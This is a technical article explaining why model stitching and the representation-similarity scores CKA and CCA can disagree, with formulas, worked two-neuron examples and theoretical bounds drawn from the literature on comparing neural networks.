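# Disagreement between model stitching and the similarity scores CKA and CCA

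## What stitching, CKA and CCA measure

Model stitching, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are methods for comparing how two neural networks work internally. In stitching, a researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks how well the combined network performs. CKA and CCA are statistics that summarise how similar two sets of internal activity are, without reference to any task. The methods often lead to opposite conclusions about the same two networks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) compared two image classifiers of the same design, one trained on labelled pictures and one that had learned its internal features without labels. CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, yet stitching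 them together lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at any layer.

Stitching was the first of these methods to be used on neural networks. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it for image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014; conference version 2015). CCA is a much older statistical technique, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues adapted to networks in *SVCCA* (2017). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues then proposed CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA became popular largely because it could match the corresponding layers of separately trained networks, which CCA mostly could not. Bansal and colleagues (2021) returned to stitching, as did Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, independently, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). Both groups compared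 its results with CKA's.

Csiszárik and colleagues also distinguished representational similarity from functional similarity. Representational similarity, which CKA and CCA measure, is how alike the activations themselves are, regardless of how the network uses them. Functional similarity, which stitching measures, is how alike the activations are in what they allow a network to do on a given task.

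### Activations as a matrix

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. To study a layer, a researcher feeds the network a fixed set of $n$ inputs and records the activations of the layer's $p$ neurons in a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations for all the inputs. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

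A second network, given the same inputs in the same order, yields a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Subtracting one matrix from the other would be pointless even when $p = q$, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks could carry out the same computation with their neurons in different orders. Every measure therefore has to disregard some differences between $X$ and $Y$. A measure's invariances are the changes to a representation that leave its value the same, and much of the disagreement between measures comes from their different invariances.

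A direction in a representation is a weighted combination of neurons, and its variance measures how much that combination fluctuates from input to input. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the most variance, then the direction with the most variance among those uncorrelated with it, and so on. Researchers usually subtract the mean from each column of $X$ and $Y$ before computing the scores below, and the formulas assume this.

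Researchers must also decide what counts as a neuron in a convolutional network, whose layers hold a grid of positions with several channels at each position. They can flatten the grid, so that every channel at every position counts as its own neuron, or treat each position as an extra row, so that only the channels count as neurons.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching cuts two trained networks, each at a chosen layer, and connects the early part of one (the source) to the later part of the other (the receiver) through a small trainable map called the stitching layer. The researcher freezes the weights of both networks, fits the stitching layer on training data, and measures the combined network's accuracy on test data.

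The source is $f_1$, the receiver is $g_2$, and the early half that originally fed the receiver is $f_2$. For an input $x$, the receiver's original network computes $g_2(f_2(x))$, and the stitched network computes $g_2(s(f_1(x)))$, where $s$ is the stitching layer.

Without the stitching layer $s$, the hybrid almost always fails, because the receiver was trained on inputs in which each neuron has a particular meaning. When Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one ImageNet classifier directly to the later layers of another, the error exceeded 99%. With a trained stitching layer after the first convolutional layer, the error was 43%, the same as for the receiver's original network.

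The usual stitching layer is an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In convolutional networks, it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix to the channels at every position and cannot move information between positions. For transformers, the design behind current language models, Bansal and colleagues applied a linear map separately to each token (a unit of the input sequence).

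The map has to stay simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and produce a good hybrid from almost any source. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched a network with random weights into a trained receiver. The penalty was high, and highest at the later layers. A successful stitch late in a network is therefore stronger evidence than one near the input, where random features produce a smaller penalty.

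Two summaries of the result are in common use. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the error of the receiver's original network:

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(g_2 \circ s \circ f_1) - \mathcal{L}(g_2 \circ f_2)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate and the minimum runs over all stitching layers of the permitted type. A penalty of zero means that the receiver is as accurate with the source's layers as with its own, and a negative penalty means that it is more accurate with the source's. Relative accuracy, which Csiszárik and colleagues prefer, is the stitched network's accuracy divided by that of the receiver's original network.

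In practice, researchers approximate the true minimum by gradient descent, which can settle on a poor map. Csiszárik and colleagues note that a stitched network's measured performance is therefore only a lower bound on what the best map could achieve. A good stitch shows that the source's activations are usable, but when a stitch performs badly, the cause could be either the activations or the fitting.

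### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Task loss matching trains the stitching layer on the task itself. For inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $t_i$ and a training loss $\ell$, it solves

$$\min_{s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g_2(s(f_1(x_i))),\, t_i\big)$$

The error signal passes back through the frozen receiver to reach $s$. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly replaced the labels $t_i$ with the outputs of the receiver's original network, so the hybrid was trained to imitate that network. They also tried the true labels and found that the two versions gave closely matching results.

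Direct matching leaves the task out. It looks for the map that best reproduces the receiver's own activations, by least squares:

$$\min_{M}\ \lVert XM - Y \rVert_F^2$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The solution has a closed form, $M = X^{+}Y$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, a generalized inverse that exists for any matrix. The researcher uses the task only afterwards, to test how well the stitched network performs.

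Least-squares matching and task loss matching can lead to different maps. Least squares weights an error in the receiver's activations by its size, whether or not the receiver uses the direction in which it occurs. Task loss matching counts an error only to the extent that it changes the output. If training on the task starts from the least-squares solution, as Csiszárik and colleagues recommend for stability, the distance to the receiver's own activations can only grow from there, even while accuracy improves. Lenc and Vedaldi had already seen this effect in a related experiment, in which they learned maps to undo the flipping of an image inside a single network. From the third convolutional layer onwards, a regression method reproduced the original activations more closely, but a map trained on the task gave much better classification.

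Direct matching shares features with both the similarity scores and task loss matching. It fits its map using only geometry, the same basis that CKA and CCA use, but reports its result as accuracy. The gap between direct and task loss matching on the same pair of layers shows how much geometric closeness fails to capture what matters for the receiver's accuracy.

### The similarity scores

Linear CKA compares the two networks' opinions, so to speak, about which inputs resemble each other. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ has one entry for every pair of inputs, the dot product of their two rows in $X$, which is large when the layer encodes both inputs in a similar way. $YY^{\top}$ holds the same information for the other network. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables, and an algebraic identity lets researchers compute it from the neurons instead:

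$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a nonlinear similarity measure. Kornblith and colleagues found that these versions gave similar results to the linear form in most experiments, and later work has mostly used the linear form.

CCA looks for directions that the two representations share. It first picks one direction $a_1$ in $X$ and one direction $b_1$ in $Y$ so that their values over the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search among directions uncorrelated with those already chosen. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

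$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\, b_i}\ \text{corr}(Xa_i,\, Yb_i), \quad Xa_i \perp Xa_j,\ Yb_i \perp Yb_j \ \text{ for all } j < i$$

CCA yields as many correlations as the narrower layer has neurons. The basic CCA score is their average, $\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i$, where $p$ is the smaller width. Some researchers average the squares instead. A score of 1 means that an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other or, if the widths differ, that a linear map recovers the narrower representation exactly from the wider one.

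The average gives a direction that barely varies the same say as one that dominates the layer. Two variants try to correct this. SVCCA, short for singular vector CCA, first reduces each representation to the principal components that together explain most of its variance, usually 99%, and then averages the canonical correlations of what remains:

$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i(\tilde X, \tilde Y)$$

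where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the reduced matrices and $k$ is the smaller number of components kept. Raghu and colleagues argued that the discarded directions are mostly noise. In one of their networks, 25 directions chosen by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of the layer.

Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, keeps every direction and takes a weighted average. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, had noticed that many canonical directions went on changing during training long after a network's performance had levelled off, and concluded that these directions were not needed for the task. Their score is

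$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{j} \lvert \langle Xa_i,\, X_{\cdot j} \rangle \rvert$$

with each $Xa_i$ scaled to unit length and $X_{\cdot j}$ the $j$-th column of $X$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large when the direction accounts for much of what the neurons in $X$ do. Since only $X$ sets the weights, swapping the two networks can change the score.

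CKA applies a weighting of the same sort to both networks at once. Let $u_i$ be the pattern that the $i$-th principal component of $X$ traces over the inputs, scaled to unit length, and $\lambda_i$ its variance (up to a constant). Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation and linear CKA are then

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

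Both formulas add up the same overlaps between patterns. CCA counts them all equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components involved. If a few components hold most of the variance, as often happens in trained networks, they largely determine the value of CKA.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a more literal approach. It rotates or reflects one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance that remains:

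$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \Big(\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_*\Big)^{1/2}$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal axes. When the layers differ in width, researchers can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros (*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, 2024). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) revived the classical Procrustes distance as a rival to CKA and CCA in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They scale both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1 and use the squared distance, which then runs from 0 to 2. For matrices scaled this way, the Procrustes distance depends on the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, while the numerator of CKA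 is the sum of their squares. Squaring gives more weight to the largest values, so weaker shared directions count for relatively more in the Procrustes distance.

### What each measure ignores

The table lists the properties that matter most when two measures conflict. "Shift" means adding the same vector to every input's activations, and "uniform rescaling" means multiplying all activations by one positive number. The row for the Procrustes distance applies to matrices that have been centred and scaled to a norm of 1.

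| Measure | Changes that leave the value the same | Symmetric? | Uses the task? | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task loss matching | Any invertible affine change to the source's activations; with a 1×1 convolution, only changes that treat every position alike | No | Yes, for fitting and scoring | Percentage points of error, or relative accuracy |
| Stitching, direct matching | As for task loss matching | No | For scoring only | Percentage points of error, or relative accuracy |
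| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shift | Yes | No | Score from 0 to 1 |
| CCA (mean correlation) | Any invertible affine change to either representation | Yes | No | Score from 0 to 1 |
| SVCCA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shift; other invertible linear changes only if the same subspace survives the cut | Yes | No | Score from 0 to 1 |
| PWCCA | Reordering of neurons, uniform rescaling and shift in the representation that sets the weights; any invertible affine change in the other | No | No | Score from 0 to 1 |
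| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shift | Yes | No | Distance from 0 to √2 (squared, 0 to 2) |

The table differs on PWCCA from the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), which lists the measure as sensitive to the order of neurons. PWCCA's weights are sums over all neurons, so reordering the neurons cannot affect them.

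Researchers disagree about which changes to a representation a similarity measure should ignore. The argument for ignoring every invertible linear change is that the next layer begins with a linear step and could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues accept that the network's output would be the same, but argue that a measure should still take scale into account, because training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions and networks trained from different starting points tend to develop similar large principal components. They also prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activation matrix has full rank, a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes returns the same value for any representation. CCA therefore needs many more inputs than neurons, which for wide convolutional layers can mean more inputs than the training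 set contains.

Bansal and colleagues point out that CKA's narrower invariance can still hide important differences. Shuffling the positions in a flattened convolutional layer is an orthogonal change, so it leaves CKA unchanged, but it destroys the spatial layout that the later layers depend on. A 1×1 convolution cannot restore that layout, so stitching with one would reveal the damage. In stitching, the researcher chooses which differences to ignore by choosing the type of map. The result applies only to one task and one receiving network, though, and it can change if the two networks swap roles.

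### When the verdicts conflict

A similarity score can be high or low and a stitch can be good or bad, which makes four combinations:

| | Good stitch | Bad stitch |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Agreement: the layers are similar | Disagreement: the layers look alike, but the receiver cannot work from the source |
| Low score | Disagreement: the layers look different, but the receiver works from the source | Agreement: the layers are different |

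The similarity score can be low even when the stitch is good if the source contains all the information the receiver uses, plus much that it doesn't use. The extra information lowers CKA, but the stitching layer can discard it. The example at the start of this section, with CKA as low as 0.35 and a penalty of at most 3 points, belongs in this cell.

A high score can accompany a bad stitch when the source lacks some low-variance detail that the receiver relies on, because losing it barely changes CKA. It can also happen because of a difference that doesn't lower the score but that the stitching layer cannot undo, such as the shuffled positions. Csiszárik and colleagues observe that rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at exactly 1 but can ruin the network's performance. This is a hazard for anyone who plugs in activations with no map, or picks a map by maximising CKA, but a trained affine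 stitching layer would rotate the activations back.

These labels mean little without a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) stress in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that raw CKA does not fall to zero for unrelated representations. Its chance level rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. For two independent sets of random noise with equal variance in every direction, the formula gives roughly $d/(n+d)$ for $d$ neurons and $n$ inputs, or about one half when the two numbers are equal. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle the rows of one matrix, which breaks the link between the networks' responses to the same input, and recompute the score each time. They count any score within the range that shuffling commonly produces as zero and rescale higher scores so that a perfect match remains 1. They also warn against reporting only the best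 match among many pairs of layers, because the maximum of many chance scores grows with the number of pairs.

Two networks trained on the same data can easily score above chance. A more demanding comparison uses networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their initial weights and other random choices in training. Ding and colleagues call a difference detectable only if it exceeds the difference between two such networks. Many seemingly high scores are not high by this standard. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of networks that differed in initialisation and measured CKA between the receiver's own activations and the source's activations after stitching. The average was 0.92 for a residual network and 0.88 for a simpler 10-layer one, so a CKA of 0.7 is low by comparison.

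Stitching has equivalent reference points. An untrained source network shows how bad a stitch can get, while Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained with different seeds and on different samples can be stitched at every layer with almost no penalty. The seed baseline is still a convention that assumes such networks are essentially the same inside, but Ding and colleagues found that the seed alone sometimes changes what a simple classifier can extract from a layer.

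## Theory: why the measures can disagree and when one implies the other

Similarity scores and stitching can disagree even in networks with only two neurons per layer, where a reader can check every score by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to answer a yes-or-no question, with the answer coded as a label $t$ of +1 or −1. The inputs also have two nuisance features, $a$ and $b$, that are unrelated to the answer, such as the brightness of a photograph's background. Each nuisance feature equals +10 or −10. Eight inputs cover every combination of the signs of $t$, $a$ and $b$ once, so all three average zero and no two are correlated. The label has variance 1, and each nuisance feature has variance 100.

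In the first pair of networks, the two layers share the signal but have different nuisances. The source's neurons hold $t$ and $a$, and the receiver's hold $t$ and $b$. The receiver's later layers answer yes when the first neuron is positive and ignore the second, so its original network is always right. The scores depend on these products:

$$X^{\top}X = Y^{\top}Y = 8\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 100\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^{\top}Y = 8\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

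Linear CKA is therefore

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{8^2 \times 1^2}{\big(8\sqrt{1^2 + 100^2}\big)^2} = \frac{1}{10001} \approx 0.0001$$

CCA pairs $t$ with $t$, which have a correlation of 1, and then pairs the remaining directions, $a$ and $b$, which have a correlation of 0, so the mean is 0.5. PWCCA weights each direction by its dot products with the source's neurons. With both directions scaled to unit length, the weights are $\sqrt{8}$ for the signal and $10\sqrt{8}$ for the nuisance, a ratio of 1 to 10, so PWCCA is $(1 \times 1 + 10 \times 0)/11 \approx 0.09$.

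A map that passes on the first neuron and sets the second to zero gives the receiver everything it uses, so the stitching penalty is zero. Direct matching produces the same map, because $a$ does not help predict $b$ and the best least-squares prediction of $b$ is therefore zero.

In the second pair, the layers share the nuisance and the source lacks the signal. The receiver holds $t$ and $a$. The source holds $a$ and an irrelevant feature $u$, which is +1 or −1 regardless of the label. The eight inputs now cover the combinations of $t$, $u$ and $a$. The only nonzero entry of $X^{\top}Y$ is $8 \times 100$, so CKA is $100^2/10001 \approx 0.9999$. The canonical correlations are again 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5, but the correlation of 1 now belongs to the heavily weighted direction, so PWCCA is $10/11 \approx 0.91$. Stitching can do no better than chance with any map from the source's activations,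 linear or otherwise, because each combination of $u$ and $a$ occurs once with the label +1 and once with −1.

| | Shared signal | Shared nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Share of the receiver's variance that the source explains | 1% | 99% |
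| Accuracy after stitching | 100% | 50% |

The nuisance direction holds 100/101 (99.01%) of each layer's variance, so SVCCA's usual 99% cut-off removes the signal. Every score except mean CCA is far higher for the useless source than for the perfect one. Mean CCA is the same for both, because each shares one direction in two and mean CCA doesn't depend on which one.

The example depends on the signal having low variance. If the signal had variance 100 and the nuisances variance 1, CKA would be 0.9999 for the pair that stitches and 0.0001 for the pair that doesn't. CKA is a good guide to function to the extent that the features a network uses are also its most variable ones, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

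### How heavily each score weights a direction

The scores in the table differ mainly in how much weight they give the nuisance relative to the signal. The nuisance's standard deviation is 10 times the signal's. CCA weights the two equally, while PWCCA gives the nuisance 10 times the signal's weight, the Procrustes distance 100 times, and CKA 10,000 times. These relative weights are the zeroth, first, second and fourth powers of the ratio of standard deviations.

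Ding and colleagues make the comparison for a more general case, in which two representations contain the same patterns over the inputs at different sizes. In technical terms, they share their singular vectors but not their singular values. If pattern $i$ has size $\sigma_i$ in one representation and $\tau_i$ in the other, all nonzero, then

$$\rho_i = 1 \text{ for all } i, \qquad d^2 = \sum_i (\sigma_i - \tau_i)^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}\ \sqrt{\sum_i \tau_i^4}}$$

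CCA gives a perfect score whatever the sizes. The Procrustes distance $d$ adds up the differences in size, whereas CKA depends on products of squared sizes.

Suppose a receiver's layer has one pattern of size 10 and a hundred of size 1, so the small patterns together hold half the variance. A source has the same patterns, but with the small ones shrunk to a tenth of their size. CCA is exactly 1, CKA is 0.995, and the squared Procrustes distance, after the usual scaling, is 0.45 out of a possible 2. If the source instead has a single neuron that carries only the large pattern, CCA is still 1 (it averages over the narrower layer), CKA is still 0.995, and the squared Procrustes distance rises only to 0.59. An affine stitching layer could restore the shrunken patterns but not the missing ones, and their absence would ruin the stitch if the receiver relied on them. The Procrustes distance detects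 both changes, which CKA barely does, but it doesn't separate the harmless one from the harmful one very well.

Ding and colleagues suggest these formulas may explain two weaknesses they found in practice. Random initialisation seems to add noise mostly to unimportant components, and CCA may give those components too much weight. CKA hardly changed when they deleted all but the largest components.

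### Useless coordinates and shuffled positions

Bansal and colleagues give an argument for stitching that works like the shared-signal pair on a larger scale. Take a representation and append 1,000 neurons that produce random Gaussian noise. A stitching layer can drop them, but they lower CKA between the old version and the new one, by an amount that is easy to work out in a simple case. If the original layer has 64 uncorrelated neurons and every neuron, old or new, has the same variance, CKA is

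$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{64}\ \sqrt{64 + 1000}} \approx 0.25$$

Mean CCA would stay at 1 because a linear map still recovers the narrower layer exactly from the wider one. It falls only when both layers have useless neurons of their own, as in the worked example.

An appendix to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes two representations that are identical except that one has irrelevant noise spread over many neurons. It shows that as the noise grows, CKA drops to a value on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the clean representation occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.03.

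Shuffling the positions of a flattened convolutional layer can cause the opposite error, in which CKA stays at exactly 1 but a stitch through a 1×1 convolution fails. Consider a layer with one channel and three positions, $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and a receiver that checks whether the first value is larger than the second. After a shuffle to $(x_2, x_3, x_1)$, the receiver compares $x_2$ with $x_3$ instead. A 1×1 convolution here can only multiply all three values by the same number and add the same constant, so it cannot restore the comparison of $x_1$ with $x_2$.

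The source has lost no information here, since an affine map over the whole flattened layer would restore the original positions. The stitch fails because the researcher chose a map that preserves position, which is sensible when the receiver does too. The CKA result also depends on how the researcher handles position. If each position is treated as an extra row, the shuffle pairs the wrong rows and CKA drops.

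Deleting useless neurons does not harm the network, even though the deletion is not an orthogonal transformation or even an invertible one. Because of this and the shuffling example, Bansal and colleagues question whether orthogonal transformations are the right changes for a similarity measure to ignore.

### Stitching loss as missing information

These examples show that each measure can mislead, but they leave open whether some more exact notion of similarity would make the two agree. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define both kinds of similarity in terms of information. They start from the fact that a predictor of limited power may be unable to extract everything a representation contains. For a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid Z)$ be the lowest cross-entropy loss (the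 usual training loss for classifiers) that any member can achieve when it predicts the label $T$ from the activations $Z$. The information about $T$ that the receiver's activations $Z_2$ add to the source's activations $Z_1$, and that the family can use, is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to T \mid Z_1) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid Z_1) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid Z_1, Z_2)$$

To connect this with stitching, they let the family consist of the receiver's later layers $g_2$, applied to their own activations, and all the stitched versions $g_2 \circ s$. With only $Z_1$ available, the lowest loss is that of the best stitched network. With both sets of activations available, it is that of the best stitched network or the original network, whichever is lower. Subtracting gives

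$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_2 \to T \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\ \min_{s}\, \text{CE}(g_2 \circ s \circ f_1) - \text{CE}(g_2 \circ f_2)\Big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. Training a stitching layer by task loss matching therefore amounts to estimating how much usable information the source lacks. The equality holds almost by construction, since the family contains exactly the networks that stitching compares, but it gives the gap a meaningful unit. In the shared-signal pair, the gap is zero. In the shared-nuisance pair, the best a stitched network can do is to give each answer a probability of one half, which costs one bit per input, while a confident original network has almost no loss. The source is missing one bit, which is all there is to know about a yes-or-no label. Unlike the stitching penalty, this quantity uses loss rather than error rate, and it counts a stitch that improves on the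 original network as zero.

Almudévar and Ortega also state a version without limits on the stitching layer, for a receiver whose later layers make the best possible use of its activations. They claim that a source can then match the original network's loss if and only if $Z_2$ contains no information about the label beyond what is already in $Z_1$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary in general. Suppose two layers each hold a single noisy guess at a yes-or-no label, each guess is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Either guess can replace the other with no change in loss, so the layers stitch perfectly in both directions. Yet each adds information to the other, because when the two guesses agree they are right 94% of the time. In their proof, Almudévar and Ortega infer that because the source is at least as informative as the receiver's activations, it must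 contain the same information, which does not follow.

The problem disappears when the activations completely determine the label. It does not affect the equality above, because no predictor in that family combines $Z_1$ with $Z_2$. But it does limit what we can conclude from a perfect stitch, because two equally accurate networks may stitch without loss even if they are wrong about different inputs.

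Stitching can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Within one network, a forward stitch from a layer's input to its output is certain to work if the stitching family is rich enough to include the layer itself. The reverse stitch may be impossible, because most layers discard information. The shared-nuisance pair is also asymmetric. The network that supplied $u$ and $a$ was already at chance on this task, so giving it the other network's activations cannot make it worse and could make it perfect. Almudévar and Ortega therefore recommend fitting a stitching layer in each direction and reporting the lower of the two relative accuracies.

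### What a high score guarantees

In the same framework, two layers are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. This is functional similarity for the most demanding task, reconstructing the input. Representationally similar layers are therefore functionally similar for every task whose answer depends only on the input. Similarly, layers that contain the same information about which of 100 classes an image belongs to also contain the same information about any coarser grouping of those classes.

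The converse fails because two layers can both keep all the information a task needs but discard different information that the task doesn't need. The shared-signal pair is an example.

Almudévar and Ortega prove a corresponding result for stitching layers of limited power. If some permitted map $\psi$ turns the source's activations into the receiver's exactly, then $g_2(\psi(z_1)) = g_2(z_2)$ for every input, so the stitched network gives the same outputs as the original. To score how close two layers come to this condition, they compute the share of variance that each layer explains in the other and take the lower value. Adding to the set of permitted maps cannot lower this score.

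The guarantee covers only a score of exactly 1. In the shared-nuisance pair, the best affine map explains 100/101 of the variance in either direction, a score of 0.99, yet the stitch performs at chance. Making the nuisance larger brings the score arbitrarily close to 1 without improving the stitch. No threshold below 1 therefore guarantees a good stitch for every pair of networks, although trained networks may seldom be this unfavourable. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments on vision models, the probability of a good stitch approached 1 as the explained variance approached 1.

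A bound by Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, makes clear what else has to be true. Their setting uses squared error instead of classification error. Let $R_2$ be the error of the receiver's original network and $R_{\text{stitch}}$ that of the best linear stitch. Let $E$ be the average squared error left over when a linear map predicts the receiver's activations from the source's, as in direct matching. Finally, let $\kappa$ be the receiver's sensitivity, the most that its output can move per unit of change in its activations. Then

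$$R_{\text{stitch}} \le R_2 + 2\kappa\sqrt{E R_2} + \kappa^2 E = \big(\sqrt{R_2} + \kappa\sqrt{E}\big)^2$$

The output of the least-squares map differs from the receiver's activations by $E$ on average, the later layers multiply this error by at most $\kappa^2$, and the best stitch is at least as good as the least-squares one.

In the worked example, we can take the receiver's output to be the value of its first neuron, so $\kappa = 1$ and $R_2 = 0$. For the shared-nuisance pair, the source lacks only the signal, so $E = 1$ and the bound is 1, which is exactly the error of a network that always outputs zero. The source explains 99% of the variance, but the bound depends on the absolute size of what is missing, and the missing 1% is the entire signal. For the shared-signal pair, $E = 100$ and the bound is 100, although the actual error is zero. The bound is correct but useless here, because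 it does not depend on which directions the receiver ignores.

Insulla and colleagues present the bound as a link between stitching and kernel alignment, the family of measures to which CKA belongs. In the notation of the earlier formula for CKA, where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal patterns of source and receiver and $\mu_j$ is the variance of the receiver's pattern $j$, the leftover error is

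$$E = \sum_j \mu_j \Big(1 - \sum_i \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2\Big)$$

It contains the same overlaps as CKA but weights them by the receiver's variances alone. A high CKA does not make $E$ small. In the earlier example with a hundred small patterns, a source that has lost them all still has a CKA of 0.995 with the receiver but leaves half the receiver's variance unexplained. Insulla and colleagues conclude that alignment implies stitchability, but stitchability need not imply alignment. Alignment reliably implies stitchability only when the leftover error is small relative to the receiver's sensitivity, and CKA does not determine whether it is.

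They also show that stitching is less informative at the end of a network. If only a linear layer remains in the receiver, the best linear stitch has the same error as the best linear readout from the source alone, because the stitching layer can compensate for the receiver's weights. Stitching just before the final layer therefore tests whether the answer is linearly readable from the source, much as probing does, and reveals little about compatibility with that particular receiver. The two-neuron example has this limitation too.

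### Similarity scores as averages over tasks

CKA and CCA make no use of a task, but they have an exact interpretation in terms of tasks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams derive it in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Choose an arbitrary target, meaning one number $z_i$ for each input, and fit a linear readout of that target from each representation. With a penalty on the size of the readout weights, the best weights are proportional to $X^{\top}z$ for one representation and $Y^{\top}z$ for the other. The agreement between the two readouts is the dot product of their predictions:

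$$\langle XX^{\top}z,\ YY^{\top}z\rangle = z^{\top}XX^{\top}YY^{\top}z$$

Averaging over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs gives a quantity proportional to $\text{Tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})$, the numerator of CKA, and normalising it gives CKA. If the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same steps give the mean squared canonical correlation. A penalty on weights favours high-variance directions because they need only small weights to produce a large output. Penalising the output removes that advantage, so all directions count equally in CCA.

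CKA thus measures average agreement over arbitrary labellings of the inputs, whereas stitching concerns one labelling, so the two can differ widely. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the labellings on which two representations agree most and least. In the shared-signal pair, agreement is greatest on the label $t$, while the average over all labellings is close to zero. In the shared-nuisance pair, $t$ is among the labellings with the least agreement, because the source's best linear readout of $t$ is zero for every input.

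Harvey and colleagues show that, with suitable scaling, a small Procrustes distance always implies a small average difference between readouts. The converse holds only if the representations differ in few dimensions. At the largest possible Procrustes distance, the average squared difference between readouts is $4/D$, where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the two tables of dot products differ. That is 2 when $D = 2$ but only 0.04 when $D = 100$. Small differences across many dimensions add up in the Procrustes distance but hardly affect a typical readout. These results are also about averages, so they don't guarantee similar readouts for a task that depends on one of the small differences.

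### Many geometries for one function

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) explains what would lead separately trained networks to similar internal geometries when one function can have many. It studies a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve completely. An input $x$ produces hidden activations $W_1x$ and an output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output the same, but unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, it generally changes the dot products between hidden activations. The hidden layer can also carry input features that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel them. Together, these freedoms permit almost any hidden geometry. For example, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution to a small classification problem in which the hidden activations,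 plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

The dissociation also runs the other way, because changing $W_2$ alone gives the network a new function with the same hidden layer.

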